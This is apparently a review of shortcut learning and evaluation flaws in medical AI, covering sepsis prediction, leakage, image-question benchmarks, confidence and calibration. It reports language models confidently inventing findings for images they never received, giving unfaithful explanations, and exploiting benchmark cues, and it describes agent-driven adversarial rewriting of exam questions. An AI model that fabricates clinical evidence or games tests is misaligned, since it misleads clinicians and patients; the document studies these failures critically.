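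Reliance on doctors' orders explains only part of the drop, because earlier scores are also based on less data. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. So more than half of the decline might have occurred even if Epic's model had ignored orders.

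The scoring method, which used the highest score from each stay up to the cut-off, may also have contributed. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the researchers used the whole stay for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to reach a high score, which could explain an AUC below 0.5.

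Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published good results. These included 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without more antibiotic use. These results are compatible with Kamran and colleagues' finding. An alert that only repeats one doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment by prompting a nurse or pharmacist to act, and the new workflow may have helped by itself. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

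Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. This is strong evidence that most of the new version's accuracy does not depend on those orders. False alarms are still common, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

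The new version's inputs still include medications and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The label also depends on what clinicians do. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the test left out untreated cases, which are the ones an alert could help most. The alerts were also live during the study. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that an alert may have led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would have made the model look more accurate, although sepsis rates did not rise noticeably after the model was introduced.

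A model that predicts the sepsis label early may still alert clinicians too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. An alert four hours ahead of a label based on that definition would therefore come three hours after these clinicians would have acted, though sepsis may be easier to spot in a written case than on a busy ward.

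### Notes and recorded diagnoses

Clinicians write their suspicions directly in their notes. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "suspected bile leak" and "monitor drain output" from ward rounds after surgery. A model that reads these notes can predict a complication the surgeon already expects.

The format of a note can also be a cue. If a hospital has a template that staff open only when they suspect sepsis, its headings predict sepsis regardless of what anyone types under them, until the hospital redesigns the template. If a doctor starts each day's note by copying the previous one, "possible pneumonia" can remain in the record after a scan has ruled it out, and a model that relies on the phrase will keep predicting pneumonia. A model may also infer facts the note doesn't state, such as the patient's race, from its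 wording.

A diagnosis that is already in the record is an even stronger cue. Trained staff had read the doctors' signed notes before assigning the billing codes that Ramadan and colleagues used to predict deaths so accurately. A model that reads the complete notes could therefore find much of the same information. Some of the useful codes were less obvious than "brain death". In one model, a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in importance. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code predicts survival. Deleting the codes that obviously indicate death would not remove this kind of cue.

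Developers can try to exclude anything recorded after the time of prediction, but the dates in a record are unreliable for this. For instance, US hospitals mark which conditions a patient already had on arrival, but staff add these marks after assigning the diagnosis codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored each entry.

The risk of leakage may grow as AI agents take over building clinical models. *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, cites a result on predicting death in hospital. Adding leaked variables to the information available at admission raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.242 to 0.444. This measure summarises how many flagged patients are true cases across all cut-offs. An agent that selects variables by their effect on the test score would keep the leaked ones.

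The design of foundation models for health records doesn't prevent this problem. Many learn by predicting the next entry in a patient's record, and that entry is often something a clinician did. Filling in missing values doesn't fully hide the testing pattern. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learns from patients' histories of laboratory tests. A separate model first estimates the results of tests that nobody ordered, but the predictor can still access some information about which tests took place. Training on data from more hospitals could reduce the influence of any one hospital's habits, but doctors everywhere order more tests when they are worried about a patient.

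### When is it acceptable to use clinicians' behaviour?

A model can use a doctor's order without leakage if the order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. Whether the order is a shortcut depends on what the hospital uses the model for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under the care they receive. The model becomes dangerous only when it guides that care. By the same reasoning, a hospital can use doctors' orders to predict how many beds it will need next week.

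Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that a model meant to give doctors new information should at least outperform one trained on clinicians' actions alone. They also describe how a model's reliance on test orders could confuse a doctor. She orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition, then rules it out when the result is normal. The model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test, and she may then start looking for a problem that only her earlier suspicion had suggested.

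Yang and colleagues recommend choosing in advance an observable sign that clinicians have recognized the condition, such as the first relevant order, and testing the model only on data from before that sign. This is essentially what Kamran and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues caution that the resulting drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much the model relied on clinicians, because the earlier cut-off also changes which patients and time periods the test includes. A doctor may also have worried for hours before ordering anything, and may have asked for more frequent blood pressure readings in the meantime. Removing orders from the inputs would not remove such signs of concern.

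A model that depends on tests staff order when they suspect an illness will also have the least data where staff are too few or too inexperienced to suspect it. Yang and colleagues therefore advise a hospital to first run such a model silently on its own live data and check whether the inputs exist when doctors would need the prediction.

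## Do language models use the medical evidence they are given?

Large language models learn from patterns in wording, so they are well suited to picking up clues about what a doctor suspects from a ward note, or which answer the author of an exam question has in mind. Many of these models now accept images too, and developers usually measure their medical ability with benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about a photograph, a scan or a written case. A high score shows that a model used this evidence only if it could not have reached the same score without it.

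### How to pass without the evidence

Sometimes a multiple-choice question can be answered from its options alone. Suppose the right answer to a question about an X-ray is "large left pleural effusion", and the question writer creates the wrong options, called distractors, by changing one detail at a time: "small left pleural effusion", "large right pleural effusion" and "large left pneumothorax". Someone who has never seen the X-ray can find the right answer by picking the option that has most in common with the others.

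A model can also guess from base rates. If most of the benchmark images paired with the question "Is there a fracture?" show one, "yes" is a good guess. Visually striking diseases also appear more often in picture quizzes than in clinics.

A model may also have memorized the answer. Developers collect training text from the internet, where public benchmarks and their answers are posted. This is a form of leakage, because new patients' cases have no published answers to memorize.

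Doctors use base rates too, and rightly, but the other two routes are worthless outside an exam.

### Taking the image away

Researchers at Microsoft and their collaborators stress-tested models that accept images. Much of the work used picture questions from the medical journals JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). When Nature Medicine published the results in June 2026, Topol (2026), a cardiologist who took part, wrote that the models were "not ready".

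On 1,141 JAMA questions, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them. On 743 NEJM questions, it scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone, so the small drop on those questions does not show a flaw in the model. The team therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that require the image. Each has five options, so guessing should yield 20%.

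| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, scored below chance because it usually declined to answer when there was no image, which is the right response. The other four scored far above chance.

One question consists of an image, the words "What is the diagnosis?" and five options: carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the image, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all chose dermatomyositis, which is correct. They chose it again when the options were shuffled, so they weren't relying on its position. The models may have remembered the question, or dermatomyositis may be a likely subject for a picture quiz because of its distinctive rash.

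Shuffling the answers had a modest effect across all 175 questions. Without images, GPT-5 got 10 fewer questions right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 7 fewer and o3 11 fewer, while o4-mini's score stayed the same. With images, GPT-5 got 8 more right. The team concludes that the models had relied on the position of the answers and used the image more once this cue was gone. But the differences are small and go in both directions, so they could also be largely random.

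Replacing the distractors with other plausible diagnoses had a much clearer effect. These are GPT-5's results:

| Distractors replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

When the right answer was kept but shown with four new distractors, GPT-5 did no better than chance without the image, so its earlier advantage must have depended on the original combination of options. It may have memorized the question together with its options, or the original distractors may have made the answer easier to guess, as in the pleural effusion example.

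The results in the right-hand column, by contrast, are the best evidence in the study that GPT-5 does use images. After the old distractors were replaced, the model was right 91% of the time with the image and 20% without it. The new distractors were evidently easier to rule out when the image was available. The team's summary score for robustness nevertheless counts this rise in accuracy as a weakness.

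In another version, the team replaced one distractor with "unknown", the sensible choice when there is no image. GPT-5 picked the original answer in 42.9% of cases, more often than before. Having one fewer diagnosis to choose from may explain the increase, but not why the model so often chose a diagnosis instead of "unknown".

### Swapping the image

A model's score without the image measures how much the question reveals about the answer, not whether the model uses the image when it has one. A radiologist might guess 38% of these answers correctly from the options alone, but she would still look at the image if she had it. Success without the image is therefore a fault in the benchmark. To test whether a model ignores the image, researchers have to change the image and keep the text the same, much as DeGrave and colleagues did when they edited X-rays by hand.

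The Microsoft team replaced the original image with one showing a disease from the wrong answer options, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The team sees the drops as a sign that the models had memorised links between images and answers.

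The results don't support the stronger claim that the models ignore images. If GPT-5 had ignored them, it would have repeated its old answers. Since 83% of those were right for the old images and therefore wrong for the new ones, it could have scored at most about 17%, but it scored three times that.

The remaining errors are of two kinds. When the researchers paired the dermatomyositis question with an image of porphyria, GPT-5 still answered dermatomyositis, which may mean that the familiar wording outweighed the image. Another question originally showed a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain sits too low in the skull. When the researchers substituted an image of a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered Paget disease, which was wrong for both images, so they had responded to the new image but misread it. Only the first kind of error suggests a shortcut, but accuracy scores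 count both kinds as wrong answers. The replacement images also came from an internet search, and although the team checked them by hand, they may have been harder to read than the journal's own.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models, without attaching an image or telling the models it was missing. They called a response a mirage if it described the missing image without expressing doubt. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. When asked which tissue a non-existent slide showed, GPT-5 described the filtering units of a kidney,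 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the branching fibres of heart muscle.

These results come from the interface for software developers. The consumer versions of the models flagged a missing image more often, until the researchers added a line stating that there was one attachment.

With that line in place, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, tissue slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. "Normal" and refusals were among the most frequent responses, but the model named a disease more often than it gave those two responses combined. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Because the prompt practically demanded a diagnosis, these rates provide little evidence about ordinary conversations. They are more relevant to hospital software that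 tells a model a file is attached but fails to send it.

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy, and this share was among the highest on the medical benchmarks.

This ratio overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a model that was right 75% of the time with the images could guess at random without them, score about 50%, and still keep 67% of its accuracy. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both scores lowers this to 57%.

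Asadi and colleagues also state that in every case, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their own counts from a related analysis contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 percentage points.

Their most striking result concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model is older than the benchmark, so it had probably not seen the test questions before.

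This shows that the wording of ReXVQA's questions contains strong cues to the answers, but not that the larger models used those cues. The larger models had not trained on the benchmark in this way, and neither had the radiologists, who had no chance to learn its question writers' habits. Alutaibi and Alazmi found a similar cue in image data, where image width predicted diabetic retinopathy.

### Guessing and pretending

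Benchmark designers often screen their questions by telling a model that the image is missing, asking it to guess, and removing the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's guesses with its answers to the same questions when the image was missing but the model wasn't told. The guesses were less accurate on medical benchmarks and on a general one, MMMU-Pro, where they were worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally accurate in 2. Screening by guesses therefore misses some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

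It is less clear why a model should do better when it answers as if the missing image were there. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two different modes, and that inventing an image gives it access to associations it doesn't use when it guesses. They acknowledge that this explanation is an inference. A simpler possibility is that a model answers more cautiously or with less effort when it detects that the image is missing. They also found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about that benchmark's questions.

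*Mirage Probes* examined the internal activity of two open models to find the mechanism behind mirages. A simple classifier could predict from this activity whether a question would produce a mirage, but a classifier given only the question's text could not. The results suggest two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text without involving its representations of images. In the other, it forms false visual content internally and answers as if that content came from a real image. Rewriting a benchmark's questions could prevent the first kind but not the second.

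Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by discarding every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA. On the remaining 240 questions, the models scored between 15% and 23% with the images, about as well as guessing.

The procedure also removes questions that a model got right by luck, so the results don't show that the models cannot read microscope images. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time, so the procedure would remove about half of all sound questions. The remaining questions often have wording that points to a wrong answer, and a model that combines text and image will do badly on them even if it reads the image reasonably well. The researchers recommend the cleaned sets only for ranking the models used in the cleaning.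 That ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

### When all the evidence is text

A written case cannot simply be taken away, because nothing would be left to ask about. Researchers change the options or the wording instead.

In 2025, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions, such as "Reassurance", with "none of the other answers". A model that relies on recognising a familiar answer can no longer do so, but one that understands the case should reject the remaining options and choose the new one. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* reports that all six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse on the altered questions, even though the researchers had prompted them to reason step by step. The altered questions are also harder for people, because ruling out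 every listed treatment takes more knowledge than recognising the best one. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both reliance on familiar answers and harder questions.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested 16 models on MedQA, a benchmark modelled on the US medical licensing exam. The median score was 86%. Telling the models that more than one option could be correct lowered it to 80%. For each model, the researchers then took 100 questions it had answered correctly and had an AI agent alter them in up to five rounds to try to make the model answer wrongly. The agent could invert the question, negate an answer, add distractors, or insert an irrelevant story, a misleading hint or a physiologically impossible detail, and it chose each change based on the model's previous replies. In the median model, 94%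 of the correct answers became wrong. In o4-mini, the most resistant model, 69% did.

The 94% measures how often a search for errors succeeded, not how often the models make errors. Three independent attempts that each work 60% of the time would produce the same figure. Inverting the question worked about 60% of the time by itself, which is more informative. A model asked which treatment is *not* appropriate has to give a different answer about the same patient, so the test resembles swapping the image. Many models evidently kept the answer that usually goes with such a case. But inverted questions are also harder because they can have several right answers.

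The problem also occurs with open-ended questions. On 192 health questions from a benchmark called HealthBench, the agent took a requirement that a model had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and tried to make the model break it. It succeeded in an average of 76% of cases with the six best models. Pan and colleagues also found that adding a single sentence to clinical notes, such as an appeal to authority or to a recent case, changed the models' recommendations in 81% of scenarios. Rewriting the patient's emotional tone changed them in only 24%, so random variation between answers cannot account for most of the 81%.

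In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) object that many such tests have little to do with medicine. They reviewed 33 studies and found that only 11 used situations that could plausibly arise in clinical work. They classed an earlier version of Pan and colleagues' study as implausible because its prompts were designed to deceive the model, which doctors and patients rarely try to do.

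The objection is sound for tests meant to estimate how often a model will fail in a clinic, but it has less force for tests meant to find out what the model relies on. Pfungst discovered what Clever Hans was responding to by having people question the horse from behind a screen, which nobody normally did either.

Ordinary mistakes in the text seem to harm performance less than deliberate traps. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested health-related texts with typing errors, words replaced by others that sound alike, or words deleted. In 151 of 270 combinations of model, task and type of error, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell by more than half in only 15. Models that depended on the exact wording of their input would have done worse. Deleting words did the most harm, as expected if the models use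 the words' meaning. However, the three models were old, and one task was classifying emotions in tweets.

A test of a product that patients use falls between these extremes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented in 16 versions that changed details around the symptoms. In some versions, family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7, and most changes were towards less urgent care. For example, if 5% of recommendations would have changed without such a remark, about 38% would change with one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6, but even the lower end is a large effect.

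A relative's opinion can be informative, since relatives often know how a patient normally behaves. But the symptoms were the same in both versions, and a triage nurse would have to judge whether the remark justified a longer wait. Changing the patient's race or gender had no significant effect, although the study could not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

The same study also found that ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but directed 52% of the emergencies to less urgent care than they needed, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Its crisis messages for suicidal patients appeared more often when the patient described no specific method than when the patient described one. Describing a method signals greater risk, so something other than risk must have influenced when the messages appeared.

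### Can a model's explanation be trusted?

Unlike image classifiers, language models can explain their answers. If these explanations were reliable, a doctor could use them to check whether the model had used the evidence. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the answer, so even a medically correct explanation can be unfaithful.

When the Microsoft team read models' explanations, they found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. If a model misread the image at the start, its later reasoning often built on the mistake instead of correcting it. Prompting models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy on the NEJM questions and on VQA-RAD, except for o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 percentage points.

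Mirages are the clearest proof that an explanation can be unfaithful. A model that received no image cannot have based its answer on a shadow in the left lung, even if it gives that as its reason. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between such explanations and those the models gave when they did have the image. Their text-only model also justified its answers about X-rays, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. An explanation therefore cannot establish that the model used the image.

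*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) suggests that good answers usually come with good reasoning. The researchers gave ten models the records of patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans, laboratory results and clinical notes. For 300 cases, pairs of specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis. The models' scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning were closely linked, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

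However, the same jury of three language models gave both scores, and it may score reasoning more generously after marking the diagnosis as correct. For comparison, the jury's scores had a rank correlation with the specialists' scores of 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.66 for reasoning, so its two scores correlated more strongly with each other than either did with the specialists' scores. The jury also saw only the model's output and the reference answer, not the patient's record. It could judge whether the reasoning was plausible and fitted the diagnosis, but it could not detect invented findings.

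### Real patients and newer models

The same study offers better evidence in the models' favour than the correlation. All ten models scored higher on average than the diagnoses that doctors had recorded on the ward, even though the models had no answer options to compare and could hardly have memorised the cases, which came from a hospital's own archive. The models' scores also rose by about 6% when they received the radiologists' reports as well as the scans, so they did use the additional evidence.

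The clinical notes may also have helped, since they came mainly from the treating doctors and could have contained their suspicions. But the models did not just repeat these suspicions. In 161 cases that Bassett and colleagues chose because the models and the ward doctors disagreed strongly, the specialists sided with the models more often. The comparison is not fair to the ward doctors, who had worked under pressure and with less time. The result shows that models can diagnose real patients without the cues in exam questions, but it does not show how much the images contributed beyond the text.

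Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these studies with newer ones that score higher. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised clinical tools on several medical benchmarks. Two of those benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench, are public, so higher scores on them do not establish whether the newer models use the evidence better.

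Higher scores on questions don't always carry over to other work with images. In Microsoft's tests, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five picture-question benchmarks but was slightly worse at writing reports on chest X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found a similar gap for low back pain. Ten models answered 88.4% of the written questions correctly but did poorly in a small exploratory test of diagnosing from images alone.

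Asadi and colleagues' counts allow a more direct comparison between two generations of the same model:

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without and with images | Gemini 3 Pro, without and with images |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 45% and 64% | 32% and 69% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 49% and 66% | 38% and 78% |
| MMMU-Pro | 50% and 68% | 45% and 81% |

The newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did better with the images and worse without them on all three benchmarks, so its answers depended more on what the images showed. This is progress, and it counts against the idea that larger language models learn to ignore images. But the model still did not reliably notice when an image was missing, and it reported a large stroke on a brain scan that it had not been given.

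## Why are the wrong answers confident?

The formula 1/(1 + exp(−f)) converts a classifier's raw score f into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means 95%. The model is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often the disease occurs, so that 90% of the patients given a 90% risk have it. Calibration describes groups of patients who receive the same probability and guarantees little about any one of them. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

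### A calibrated model that misses every untreated patient

Suppose a model can detect a chest drain on an X-ray and nothing else, like an extreme version of the model in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' drain study. The hospital's archive holds 1,000 X-rays:

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Risk the model gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| No drain | 20 | 780 | 2.5% |

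The model is perfectly calibrated, because its probabilities equal the observed frequencies. Its AUC is about 0.94. Of the 160,000 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, it ranks 140,400 correctly and ties on 19,200, which count as half. Yet it gives all 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung a 2.5% risk of having one, so it is 97.5% confident that each of them does not.

If all we know about a patient is that they have no drain, 2.5% is the correct risk, but the model is wrong to ignore the rest of the X-ray. A calibration test can't detect this error because it compares the predicted probabilities with the outcomes, not with what a better model could have predicted from the image. Testing patients with and without a drain separately wouldn't reveal it either, since the model is calibrated in both groups.

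Now suppose the hospital uses the model in its emergency room, on the same 1,000 patients as they arrive. Nobody has a drain yet, and 200 of them have a collapsed lung. The model gives everyone a risk of 2.5%, which amounts to predicting 25 collapsed lungs, and its AUC drops to 0.5. It still gives the same output for an X-ray without a drain, but the share of these patients who have a collapsed lung has risen from 2.5% to 20%.

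### How training inflates confidence

Log-loss does not in itself reward overconfidence. For the patients with a drain, the average loss is 0.33 if the model gives them all a risk of 90% and 0.47 if it gives 99%, because the 20 exceptions then add much more to the loss. A model that couldn't tell the exceptions from the other patients with a drain would learn to predict 90%.

A large network can separate its training cases by memorising them, and its scores then keep growing. Puli and colleagues studied a linear model that, by the end of training, gave an error probability of roughly one in a billion on the training cases, yet it got most new cases wrong when the spurious cue contradicted the label.

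The analysis also explains why these errors are confident. The margins of new exceptions follow a bell curve centred below zero. If further training doubles all the weights, the curve becomes twice as wide and its centre ends up twice as far below zero. An answer that was wrong with 90% confidence is now wrong with 98.8% confidence, but the share of wrong answers stays the same, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would not notice the change.

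A strong cue therefore pushes most patients towards an extreme probability, including those for whom it points the wrong way.

### Abstaining when the model is unsure

A common safeguard is *selective prediction*, in which the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other cases to a doctor. With a threshold of 95%, the drain model would leave the 200 patients with a drain to the doctor, because its confidence for them is 90%, and answer for the 800 without one. Its accuracy on the cases it answers would be 97.5%, up from 96% on all patients. But the doctor would check only patients who already have a drain, and the model would wrongly clear all 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung.

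Trained networks show a milder version of this problem. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested selective prediction on five datasets with known spurious correlations. In one, a network had to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat effusion with a drain, and the researchers chose the images so that the presence of a support device, such as a drain, matched the diagnosis in 90% of the training images.

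On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the networks answered fewer cases, but the worst-off groups did not benefit in the same way. In the hair-colour task, the worst group's accuracy fell, so the network was more likely to be wrong about these people when it was more confident. On the X-rays, the worst group was patients with effusion but no device, and its accuracy rose slightly and then fell. In a sentence-comparison task, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

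An invented example shows how the same threshold can help one group and harm another. Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, centred at 2 for patients who fit the shortcut and at −1 for the exceptions:

| | Accuracy when the model answers every case | Accuracy when it answers only at 88% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who fit the shortcut | 84% | 96% |
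| Exceptions | 31% | 18% |

Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. Among the exceptions, the model is right more often on these cases than on those with margins further from zero, so removing them lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve, a group's accuracy steadily rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. The effusion patients without a device started above 50%, but their margins were skewed towards confident errors, so the theorem does not apply to them.

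Abstaining on low-confidence cases worked much better for networks trained to minimise loss in the worst-performing group. Their accuracy in the worst groups rose as they abstained more often, but this training requires someone to label the spurious cue in the training images. Abstention is therefore most useful for a model that already performs about equally well across groups.

### Asking several models

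Developers can also estimate uncertainty from how much the answers vary, either between several networks trained from different random starting points or between repeated runs of a single network with random parts switched off each time. Jones and colleagues tried the second method, called Monte Carlo dropout, with ten samples per image. They found the same pattern, with slightly worse results.

These methods detect uncertainty only where the networks' predictions differ. If every network has learned that no drain means no collapsed lung, they will all give the untreated patient a risk near 2.5%, and their agreement will look like certainty. This is likely when one cue is much easier to learn than the others, as colour was for Scimeca and colleagues' networks. An ensemble is more useful when several cues are about equally easy to learn and its networks happen to learn different ones.

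### Recognising unfamiliar images

Hospitals could also run an *out-of-distribution detector*, which flags inputs that don't resemble the training data. Most detectors give each image a familiarity score and accept it if the score is above a cut-off, which is set so that 95% of ordinary images are accepted. Their error rate is the share of images unlike the training data that they also accept.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this rate for networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. They used two kinds of foreign image. Some showed water or land without a bird, so they contained the background cue but nothing the network was supposed to classify. Others, such as photographs of house numbers, contained neither the cue nor a bird.

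When the background matched the bird in 90% of the training images, the detector accepted 74% of the empty landscapes and 44% of the house numbers. When background and bird were unrelated, it accepted 60% and 15%. The estimates varied a lot between the four training runs, so the increase for landscapes is uncertain. Landscapes were hard to detect even without a spurious correlation, probably because they look like the training images.

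However, the networks did respond to the cue. They classified 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds. In a second task, where grey hair was correlated with being male, they classified 87% of bald men as grey-haired.

Better detectors solved the problem only for foreign images without the cue. Ming and colleagues compared five detectors on the bird task, with a 70% match between bird and background. The two that examined the network's internal features accepted less than 1% of the images without the cue, while the three that used only its output accepted 34–48%. But all five accepted between 58% and 77% of the empty landscapes, which contain the cue. The researchers also prove that, in a simplified model, some foreign inputs with the cue receive arbitrarily high confidence.

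None of these images were medical. The problem is arguably worse for the untreated patient in the emergency room, because an X-ray without a drain isn't unusual. The archive in the example contained 800 of them, including 20 with a collapsed lung, so a detector that accepted this patient's X-ray would be working as designed.

### Recalibrating at a new hospital

A hospital can also correct a model's probabilities using its own patients with confirmed diagnoses. This works well if only the disease rate has changed. Suppose a model recognises a collapsed lung from the lung itself and was trained on data from a hospital where 20% of patients have the condition. At a hospital where 5% have it, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 4, so the hospital should multiply the model's odds by 4/19. A predicted risk of 90% then becomes 65%.

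Recalibrating the drain model in the emergency room would raise everyone's predicted risk from 2.5% to 20%. This would remove the false reassurance, but the model still couldn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Standard recalibration maps higher scores to higher probabilities and leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so it cannot raise the AUC. At the original hospital, recalibration would change nothing because the model is already calibrated there.

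### What a language model's confidence is worth

A language model's confidence can be measured in two ways. *Stated confidence* is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it produces text. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", for example, software can read off the probability of "B". Chatbot users normally see only stated confidence.

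*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probability for nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models' typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 out of 100, although the weakest model got only 56.5% of the answers right. The researchers used an AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC here is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability.

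GPT-4o did best on both measures. It was right 98% of the time when its token probability was above the best cut-off and 66% of the time when the probability was below it. The researchers chose that cut-off on the same questions, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Token probabilities were too high overall, especially in the smaller models.

Newer models state their confidence more accurately. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 exam questions from 20 specialties. They used the *expected calibration error*, which sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

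ECE = Σ (number of answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
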